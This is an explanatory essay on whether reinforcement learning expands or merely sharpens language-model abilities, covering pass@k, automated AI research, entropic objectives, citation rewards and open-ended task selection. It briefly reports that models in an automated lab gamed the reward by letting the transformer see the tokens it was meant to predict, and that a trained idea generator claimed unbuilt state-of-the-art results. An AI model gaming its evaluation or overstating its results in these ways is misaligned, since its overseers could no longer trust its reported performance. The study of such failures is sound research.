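Each step involved 768 attempts, so the long plateau contained about 345,600 attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one success in that many attempts is 29%. At one in 10,000, the expected number of successes is about 35. Partial credit only had to make the solution common enough for ordinary training to find it.

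People still have to design training that gives the model feedback it can learn from. Practice on puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which were also about colour sequences, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder type of puzzle, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

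### Pass@k and the capability boundary

To find out whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable, researchers give a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is roughly the share of problems that the model can solve at all with a generous budget.

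The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, training makes the model much better at one problem and destroys a rare ability to solve another:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The capability boundary separates the problems a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts from those it can't. Cai and colleagues calculate that a problem the model fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 64 straight failures, the limit is 4.6%. A model may therefore solve a problem just outside the measured boundary thousands of times more often than it proposes a one-in-a-million idea.

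### The claim that training only sharpens

The present dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested open models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

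In Yue and colleagues' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. The starting models could already solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. They concluded that current training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but often makes it lose some rare solutions.

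Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

But some of the tests left little room for training to expand the range of problems a model could solve. Cai and colleagues found that a typical starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, already solved 94% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, so neither the starting model nor the trained one could have produced its rarest ideas in any number of attempts. Their evidence that the starting model already gave the trained model's reasoning a high probability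 came from only two problems.

Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did take a model beyond the limits of its starting model. The trained model beat the starting model however many attempts both were given. A small model can evidently learn new reasoning from outside, but this leaves open where the stronger model got that reasoning.

### Twenty-nine problems that were not new

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) supports the sharpening view. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of a model with 1.5 billion weights into features that people can often interpret. A short period of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and the symbols around a final answer.

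When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened those features in the starting model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from presenting answers so that the grader could find them.

They then took a related model and collected 29 school mathematics problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, but its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. A wrong first answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The result does not show what training does for problems that the starting model solves once in a million attempts.

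After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, also rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

### Agents that can look things up

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether interaction changes the result. They measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. T matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent can't search for the director's nationality until it has identified the director, so making more attempts with only one search each doesn't help.

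They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. They then gave the starting and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems, with up to five searches per attempt. The mathematics problems, for which the agent had no search tool and no training, served as a control:

| 100 problems of each type | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
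|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but pulled ahead with more attempts, the reverse of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. But few problems were gained or lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. In the control, a few problems were gained or lost for reasons unrelated to training.

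Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the dependent searches. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation also narrowed the agent's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a problem, this copy tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

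Zhai and colleagues describe their result as an expansion of the capability boundary. But when they analyzed the mechanism, they found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the starting model already had. Both descriptions can be correct, because training can make a strategy that was too rare to succeed in any of 64 attempts common enough to succeed in at least one.

### Help at the boundary

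Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains with a curriculum built from training problems that a model solved very rarely or never, given 256 attempts at each. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the smaller model on those solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but one model gained 14 points and another lost 15. Whether ordinary training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of the run.

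The curriculum's gains came partly from the teacher's solutions, which originated outside the model. Cai and colleagues did not test these solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed. For a research model, the equivalent of the teacher would be someone who already has the unorthodox idea.

### Successes that teach nothing

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that models often fail to learn from correct answers even when they produce them, contrary to what the sampling argument suggests. They trained three small models on mathematics and tracked the hard problems, which a model initially solved less than 10% of the time.

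Depending on the model, 24% to 47% of the hard problems received no correct answer in at least one of three training runs. Another 17% to 30% did receive correct answers, which earned rewards, but the model's success rate on them was still below 10% at the end of all three runs. Ensuring that every group of eight answers contained a correct one didn't help, and neither did removing the penalty for departing from the starting model.

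The correct answers to these problems often came with muddled or false reasoning. Chen, He and Zhao also found that the weight updates from these answers had little in common with those from other problems. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument, but it gives the model no method to reuse. The model could likewise fail to learn anything reusable from an unorthodox idea if it found the idea by chance and lacked the concepts to explain why it works.

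### Which conditions favour expansion?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Suppose training raises the probability of a solution from one in 10,000 to one in two. Someone who counts everything above zero as an existing ability would call this sharpening, while someone who counts only what appears within 256 attempts would call it expansion. The second description is more useful for a laboratory with a limited budget. Reinforcement learning can expand a model's support, meaning the outputs that have more than negligible probability, and the robot puzzles are the best evidence that it sometimes does.

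When the reward is pass or fail, each attempt is a single uninterrupted answer, and the model already solves most of the problems occasionally, reinforcement learning is more likely to sharpen the model's existing abilities than to expand them. The larger expansions occurred when training gave partial credit or used a teacher's solutions. Interaction probably helps too, though the evidence from the search agents is thin. The new solutions tended to combine abilities the model already had.

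A second experiment by Sun and colleagues illustrates that last condition. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises on features such as moving containers, gravity and multiple balls. After training, the model handled new combinations of these features 60% to 70% of the time, up from nearly zero. But its success rate stayed near zero on cases that needed a qualitatively different insight, such as noticing that certain starting positions make a ball repeat its path forever.

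All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most used far smaller ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would overtake the starting model. The largest laboratories now train on far more varied tasks, so the small experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about its limits.

### Why Go was easier

Reinforcement learning has produced strategies outside human convention before. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It then beat earlier versions that had learned from human games. Yue and colleagues note that such successes encouraged the belief that language models would also discover new strategies through reinforcement learning.

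Self-play largely avoids the problem of groups of attempts that all fail. When two copies of a program play each other, one wins however badly they both play, so about half of all attempts earn a reward. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures at that rate. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the player, which provides a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

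A language model cannot start from random output the way a game-playing program can start from random moves, because random tokens almost never form a sentence. It has to start from human text, and so takes on the preferences in it. Research also lacks the evenly matched opponent that a program gets by playing itself, and an experiment can take months, while a game takes minutes.

The rules of Go also determine who has won, however strange the winning moves look. Set problems in mathematics and programming have the same advantage, because someone has chosen the question and decided in advance what counts as a correct answer. They resemble Kuhn's puzzles, which scientists expect to solve by the standards of their paradigm. Revising a field's assumptions can mean changing the question or the standard, and the revision may score poorly under a reward based on the old standard.

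In 1911, an answer key for how much the sun bends starlight would have contained Einstein's early figure, which was smaller than the one he later derived from general relativity. A model that gave the later figure would have received no reward. If other answers sampled for the same question matched the key, training would have made the better answer less probable, eight years before eclipse measurements supported it.

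## What happens when the reward is a research result?

With an execution reward, a program carries out the model's idea, measures the result and computes the reward from it, so training doesn't need an answer key. An idea can be rewarded even if reviewers dislike it and nobody has published anything similar. Such a reward might therefore correct some of the preferences a model picked up from the literature, whereas a judge trained on the same papers would tend to share them.

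### An automated laboratory

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ideas written in plain English into experiments. For each idea, a language model drafts ten sets of changes to an existing program, with up to two rounds of corrections, and the system keeps the first set that can be applied to the code. A scheduler finds free graphics processors and runs the experiment.

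The system worked on two tasks. The pretraining task was to reduce the time it took to train a small transformer with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28, where loss is the model's prediction error on unseen web text. During the search, each run lasted 25 minutes and earned a reward of 1/loss. The post-training task was to find a better way than GRPO to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion weights. The score was the highest accuracy the model reached on a set of test problems within a fixed time.

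In early trials, models several times changed the transformer in a way that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then locked the evaluation code. An execution reward measures whatever the program computes, so a model can raise its reward without doing better research.

The first method was evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round. After the first round, half of the requests included ideas that had beaten the baseline, with instructions to combine them in new ways. The other half included a sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to propose something completely different. The share of new directions shrank over ten rounds.

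| | Post-training accuracy | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Execution-guided search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy figure comes from the best student in a Stanford graduate course that set the same task. A lead of 0.6 points over that student could easily be luck, since the search kept the best of about 500 scores. The 2.1-minute figure is the record from a public speed contest, where people optimised training time directly. The search instead optimised the loss reached after 25 minutes, which puts it at some disadvantage, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

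Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the 69.4% method in the second round. It dropped GRPO's reweighting and clipping steps, returned to a plain policy gradient, and tuned the settings. Policy gradients are the basic form of this kind of reinforcement learning and are decades older than GRPO. In this setup, at least, experimental results led the model away from the field's preference for a newer and more elaborate algorithm, though the method it found was still a textbook one with good settings. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation that includes this work, Yang (2026) modestly describes the achievement as a search over more "learning algorithm configurations" than people could explore by hand.

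A language model sorted the ideas into changes of settings and changes of algorithm, and classified 95% of GPT-5's ideas for the post-training task as algorithmic. In the pretraining task, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had an average loss of 3.89, much worse than the 3.25 for its changes of settings. But its best algorithmic idea reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 of its best change of settings.

### Why the average rose and the best did not

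Si and colleagues also used the execution reward to train a model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. At each step the model proposed 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pretraining task, and ideas that failed to run earned zero. Average accuracy on the post-training task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 steps, and the average pretraining reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps. The best result in each batch did not clearly improve over training.

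Both averages ended below the score of the unchanged baseline program, which was 48% for post-training and about 0.307 for pretraining (1/3.255), because ideas that failed to run scored zero. If every pretraining idea that ran had matched the baseline, the rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. The model could have achieved its whole improvement by proposing ideas that were easier to code.

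The model's behaviour fits that explanation. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, and the reasoning became shorter during training. In the pretraining task, the model converged on two simple changes. One replaced a standard component called RMSNorm with the older LayerNorm, and the other averaged the weights from several points in training. These two changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

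*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes an explanation by Sinha, Elango and Liu that applies here, a loop in which common outcomes get richer. When training maximises the average reward, the total push toward an idea is roughly

(share of attempts) × (reward − average reward)

The push that training gives an idea is its share of attempts multiplied by how far its reward beats the average. An idea that makes up 40% of attempts and beats the average by 0.05 gets a push of 0.02. A far better idea that beats the average by 0.3 but makes up only 0.1% of attempts gets 0.0003, about 67 times less. The push makes the common idea more common, so its next push is larger. The rare idea would also be absent from 88% of batches of 128 attempts.

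Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising ideas that resembled those of the previous step. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but rewards rose no faster than before. The team stopped these runs early, so the remedies might still work with more training.

The reward also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded its own ideas for the post-training task, 84% of them ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. An excellent idea that the coder cannot implement gets the same zero reward as a worthless one, and Si and colleagues report that complicated changes failed most often. Unfamiliar ideas are probably at a further disadvantage because there is less existing code to copy. Better coding agents would reduce this bias, and the models in this experiment are now well behind the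 best.

### Rewarding the best result

Maximising the average makes sense for a chatbot, which has to answer many people well. A researcher looking for one new method can throw away everything except the best attempt. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, therefore trained a model with an entropic objective, which gives high rewards exponentially more weight. In the same units as the reward, it is

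J_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

where r is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β is a positive number that sets the emphasis on high rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β, which doesn't change the ranking of ideas at a given β. When β is small,

J_β ≈ E[r] + (β/2) Var(r)

so the objective is the average plus a bonus for variable results. As β grows, J_β approaches the highest reward that any attempt can earn.

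Suppose that a safe idea always scores 0.6, while a risky one scores 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.3 otherwise. With β = 10, the value of the risky idea is

(1/10) log(0.1e⁹ + 0.9e³) ≈ 0.67

| | Average reward | J_β with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe idea | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risky idea | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The ranking flips at a β of about 7.3. A laboratory that can try the risky idea 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one 0.9, while it would never get more than 0.6 from the safe idea.

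The full method, TTT-Discover, keeps training the model on its own attempts at a single problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, which cost about $500 per problem. They adjusted β during training because a large β made early training unstable and a small one left almost no signal later.

The method also lets the model start from its earlier solutions. A program chooses among them by the best result each has led to so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Using the best result instead of the average follows the same logic as the entropic objective.

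These were the main results, compared with the records at the time:

| Problem | Better is | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-processor program, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | None | 1,161 |
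| Programming contest on fishing nets | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover fell short of the record on the second inequality. It tied the record for packing circles into a square and did not clearly beat the best human entry in another contest for GPU programs. For the fishing-net contest, it started from another AI system's program that would already have placed fifth.

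On Erdős's problem, which asks how evenly, in a certain sense, one can split a set of whole numbers, the new solution was an asymmetric function with 600 steps. The previous record, by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, was symmetric and had 95 steps. The objective explains only part of this apparent departure from convention. The best of 25,600 attempts without any training scored 0.380906, which was already more than a third of the way from AlphaEvolve's record to the new one.

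Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the graphics-processor program. The times are in microseconds:

| | Can start from earlier solutions | Always starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with the entropic objective | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Trains with the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Each figure comes from the best program in one run, so chance plays a part. Still, the entropic objective made almost no difference when every attempt started afresh, but it cut the time by about 40% when the model could build on earlier work. Rewarding the best result seems to help mainly when good results can accumulate.

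Experts who reviewed the solutions saw familiar strategies. The organisers of the graphics-processor contest wrote that the winning program took the same approach as the best human ones but carried it out better. Eric Sun of MIT called the solution for cell data a simple improvement in line with the existing method, and warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insight. The method that found these solutions needs a reward that varies continuously, so it cannot yet handle problems where an attempt either passes or fails.

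### Keeping weak directions alive

Exponential weighting may lead training to abandon a better approach because the first attempt at it was crude and scored low. With β = 10, an attempt that scores 0.4 gets only 14% of the weight of one that scores 0.6 (e⁻² ≈ 0.14).

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for curiosity to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the model picks a token other than its most probable one, training adds a bonus if the change was harder to predict than average and a penalty if it was easier. The weight of the curiosity reward shrinks as training goes on.

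Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on six mathematical problems, using models with 8, 14 and 235 billion weights and averaging three runs. CURIO did better on five problems at every size and tied on circle packing. The largest gain was on a problem about constructing matrices, where the biggest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928, while the two smaller models gained only 3% to 4%. For most tasks, however, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus's strength by trying several values on the same tasks, which gives CURIO an advantage over a control with nothing to tune. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks.

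CURIO's programs were also more varied by a measure that compares their length, number of lines and characters. But two programs can differ in all of these and still use the same algorithm. An odd variable name might also raise the prediction network's error as much as a new strategy would. Feng and colleagues warn that neither measure shows that the ideas are new. Their results are decent evidence that a curiosity bonus can raise scores, but weak evidence that it leads a model away from familiar approaches.

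### Citations as a reward

Many research questions have no score that a program can compute. For these, a developer could reward ideas that resemble work other researchers went on to cite. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, each pair from the same field and period. The judge earned a reward for picking the paper with more citations. The team then trained a second model to propose follow-ups to a given paper. The judge compared every pair of proposals in a batch, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

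They tested the judge well beyond its training data. These are the results for a model with 30 billion weights:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period and fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
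| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A correct answer counted only if the judge picked the same paper when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%. One small model began at 5.3%, which suggests that it usually chose papers by their position. Some of the improvement in such models must come from becoming less biased by position.

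The tests in other fields suggest that part of what the judge learned is general. Training on every field raised its physics score by 16.8 points, and training on computer science alone raised it by 6.5. For an older model with 32 billion weights, training on computer science alone worked about as well as training on all fields. The judge also kept gains of roughly 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, so it had learned more than which names are famous and which subjects are popular.

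It is unclear whether the judge learned foresight. The test on 2025 papers rules out simple memorisation, but research fashions rarely change completely in a year, and those papers had little time to collect citations. A judge that had learned only what was popular in 2024 might do very well on this test. The actual judge's success at predicting online attention could also come from learning what people notice.

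Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but their labels include only the citations it had received by the day they counted. Suppose paper A gets 100 citations a year for three years and then none, while paper B gets five a year for five years and then 200 a year. After three years A leads by 300 to 15, but after seven years B leads by 425 to 300. A judge trained on the early count learns to reject B. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss papers whose influence comes late, which could include much of the work that starts a new paradigm.

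*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides even less evidence of foresight. The researchers extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers and trained a reward model to place the idea in one of five citation levels. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. But the training and test papers both came from 2010 to 2024, and the model was not tested on later years or on fields outside computer science and related work. The underlying language model had also been trained on text written after most of these papers appeared. It would need little foresight to rate a 2012 idea about neural networks highly, because that text covers the later success of neural networks.

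A better test would use a judge limited to the text and citations available by 2010. Researchers could compare its judgments of papers from that year with the papers' citations a decade later, especially for papers that few people cited at first.

### Ideas that please the judge

Both teams report better ideas after training, but language models judged the ideas and nobody carried them out. Three models preferred the proposals of Tong and colleagues' larger trained model to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to write proposals that a language model prefers, and training the judge on citations added the rest. Citation training made a larger difference for follow-ups to papers published after the training period, where the figure was 83.0%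 with it and 70.5% without it.

In Kale and colleagues' study, the share of ideas that a majority of three judge models rated as impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, while GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% as impactful, but both ranked the trained model first.

One of its proposals, for detecting fake faces, names a new network and claims that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it. The proposal reads like a successful paper, and a reward learned from successful papers may well encourage this. In the earlier experiment where researchers carried out model-written ideas, reviewers became less enthusiastic about those ideas once they saw results.

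*TIGER* (2026) describes a reward that guards against some of this. A model rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and the reward falls if the idea presents expected outcomes as established or repackages existing work. The taste score comes from one researcher's judgements instead of a whole community's. Many such rewards, each based on a different person, could preserve disagreements that citation counts average out, though a model trained on any one of them would still learn that person's blind spots.

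### What a benchmark takes for granted

An execution reward can favour a method over one with a better reputation. The plain policy gradient won because it scored higher, regardless of how many recent papers used GRPO. A citation reward would be unlikely to favour it. But citations can reward a paper for asking a new question or proposing a new test, while a program that reports accuracy on a fixed set of problems gives no credit for showing that they are the wrong problems.

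The pretraining task in Si and colleagues' experiment assumes much of the current paradigm: a small transformer, a fixed collection of web text, 25 minutes of training, and success at predicting the next token. A method that shows its advantage only after a week of training would lose, and Si and colleagues did not test whether their winning ideas still work at a larger scale. A system that learns without predicting tokens would have no next-token loss to measure.

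Even a method that fits the rules has to work within a training recipe that people tuned for competing methods. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Changes involving Muon mostly helped in several training setups, but a similar change made the result worse in a setup whose standard recipe already used Muon. The score depended on both the change and the recipe, so a different starting recipe could have reversed the result.

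Wang and colleagues study whether language models can predict such results before anyone runs the experiment. Giving the models records from the same setup raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. They also mention work that uses predicted results as training rewards, which saves computing time. Using predictions this way would also make the reward depend on past experiments and the predictor's training text, so an idea unlike anything in either could get a bad score without being tested.

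A new paradigm may also score worse at first for good reasons. Suppose an established method scores 70 and improves by one point a year, while a new one scores 50 and would improve by five points a year if people worked on it. The new method would catch up after five years. But if a laboratory always works on the method with the highest current score, the new one stays at 50. The entropic objective does not solve this, because it favours rare high scores on today's test and the new method has none. CURIO's bonus might prolong exploration of the new method, but only within a single training run.

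ImageNet is a partial counterexample, because a fixed benchmark helped to displace hand-designed features in a single year. Researchers could use it to show the strength of convolutional networks once the networks were ready, but earlier scores would have given a laboratory little reason to keep working on them.

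## Can a learned sense of what is interesting guide open-ended search without confining it?

In a benchmark, the question is fixed and only the methods vary. Researchers who study open-endedness want to drop that restriction, and are trying to build systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. Such systems have to choose their own tasks, and one that chose well might keep working on an approach that scores badly today. Developers now often use a language model to choose the tasks, by asking it what people would find interesting.

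### Searching without a goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that a goal can mislead a search. To escape a Chinese finger trap, you first have to push your fingers together, and a search that rewards pulling them apart would never find this out. Lehman and Stanley replaced the goal with novelty. Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves small neural networks that control simulated robots, and gives each robot x the score

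ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The robots with the highest scores reproduce. If dist is the distance between the places where two robots stop, and k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 2. One that stops 5, 6 and 7 metres away scores 6, even if it is farther from the exit.

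In mazes with dead ends near the exit, novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to it. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked farther. It first rewards the robots for falling over in different ways, but once it has run out of new ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

These results support exploring ideas that score badly, but novelty search depends on a distance measure that researchers must design for each problem. Lehman and Stanley considered the danger of "endless meandering" and argued that the problem itself usually limits it, since a robot in a maze can stop in only so many places. Research has no such limit, so a program could train one network at a thousand slightly different speeds, and every run would be new by some measure.

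A search will also exploit flaws in a hand-written measure. Lehman and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the results to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally but not as intended. Rewarding unpredictability has a well-known flaw called the noisy TV problem. Static is always unpredictable, so an agent may watch it forever and learn nothing.

One remedy is to have the agent practise tasks on which it shows learning progress, meaning that its success rate is changing. This rules out static and impossible tasks but not trivial ones, so an agent could go on indefinitely learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways.

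### How OMNI chooses tasks

Lehman and Stanley later worked with Zhang and colleagues on a filter for trivial tasks, *OMNI* (2023). It used a language model as a "model of interestingness" to select tasks worth pursuing. They reasoned that people constantly write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their text should have learned their judgement.

OMNI begins with learning progress. For each task, it keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate, adjusts both to emphasise changes at low success rates, and takes the absolute difference. A task gets a high weight wᵢ if the agent is improving at it or forgetting it. A language model then sees a description of the environment and a list of the tasks that the agent does well, and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. The agent practises task i with probability

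wᵢmᵢ / Σ wⱼmⱼ

where m is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that only changed a number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. Another 1,023 tasks stood for extremely hard ones, and the agent always failed them. The table gives medians over ten runs and counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

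| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned | Success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The language model, GPT-3, worked almost as well as a filter that had been given the correct answers. But it takes little sense of what is interesting to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood resembles collecting one. The researchers had also decided in advance which tasks counted as boring, so the experiment could not show whether the model would identify a valuable task that most people would dismiss.

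OMNI's filter steered its agent away from boring tasks, but the agent also learned about 68 of them, compared with about 46 for an agent guided by learning progress alone. Presumably its practice on the interesting tasks carried over. Rejecting the boring tasks did little harm in Crafter because the accepted tasks taught the same skills, but an unorthodox research idea may need work that no orthodox project would do.

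In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with two when it used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so some of this advantage probably came from proposing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

### Tasks written as code

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model creates the worlds as well as the tasks. The program picks a task at random from an archive of successes and failures and gives the model the tasks most similar to it. The model proposes a new task and writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a test of success. The model then compares the proposal with similar tasks in the archive, and the program discards the proposal if the model classifies it as uninteresting. A simulated robot trains on the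 rest. If the robot can't learn a task, the model revises the code, for instance by simplifying the world.

In one run that began with three tasks, the robot learned 16 new ones and failed at six. The final check rejected only one task, so most of the filtering must have happened earlier, when the model chose which tasks to propose. The tasks combined bridges, gaps, moving platforms and boxes.

Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the tasks significantly less varied. Faldor and colleagues measured this in longer runs that skipped training and assumed the robot would master every task. They also counted the tasks the system created and solved over time, but only those that a language model classified as interesting. That measure favors a system that uses a language model to choose its tasks.

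*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer systems that rely more on what an agent discovers. SENSEI learns to predict its environment and explores where its predictions are uncertain, though its notion of what is interesting is fixed before it starts. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and looks for events they predict badly. AutoDiscovery chooses hypotheses to test on real datasets and rewards results that change a language model's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. People still supply WorldLLM's range of possible hypotheses and AutoDiscovery's datasets.

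### What happens to a task the filter wrongly rejects

A filter that learned from human text may keep only what people have already found interesting. In early 2011, such a filter might have kept the fiftieth hand-designed feature for image recognition and rejected a convolutional network as a dead end. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) adds that people and machines learn differently, so a task that would teach a person something may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. Language models' judgements of novelty can also change with the wording of a prompt, so some rejections may be close to accidental.

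Because of OMNI's multiplier, an agent may almost never practise a task that the filter wrongly rejects. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at 100 tasks and the filter accepts ten of them. The weights add up to 10 + 90 × 0.001 = 10.09, so each rejected task gets about one in 10,090 practice sessions instead of one in 100. In 10,000 sessions, the agent would practise a given rejected task about once instead of 100 times, with a 37% chance of never practising it.

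The rejected task then gets a second penalty, for low learning progress. If the agent doesn't practise the task and learns nothing relevant elsewhere, its success rate on the task stays flat, so the measured learning progress falls toward zero. Later tasks that build on the rejected one also become harder to reach.

Removing the filter would not necessarily improve the search. If the agent could learn a million tasks and the filter accepted 1,000, a valuable task that was wrongly rejected would get one session in two million with the filter and one in a million without it. When trivial tasks are that common, the valuable task gets almost no sessions either way, and only a better filter would help.

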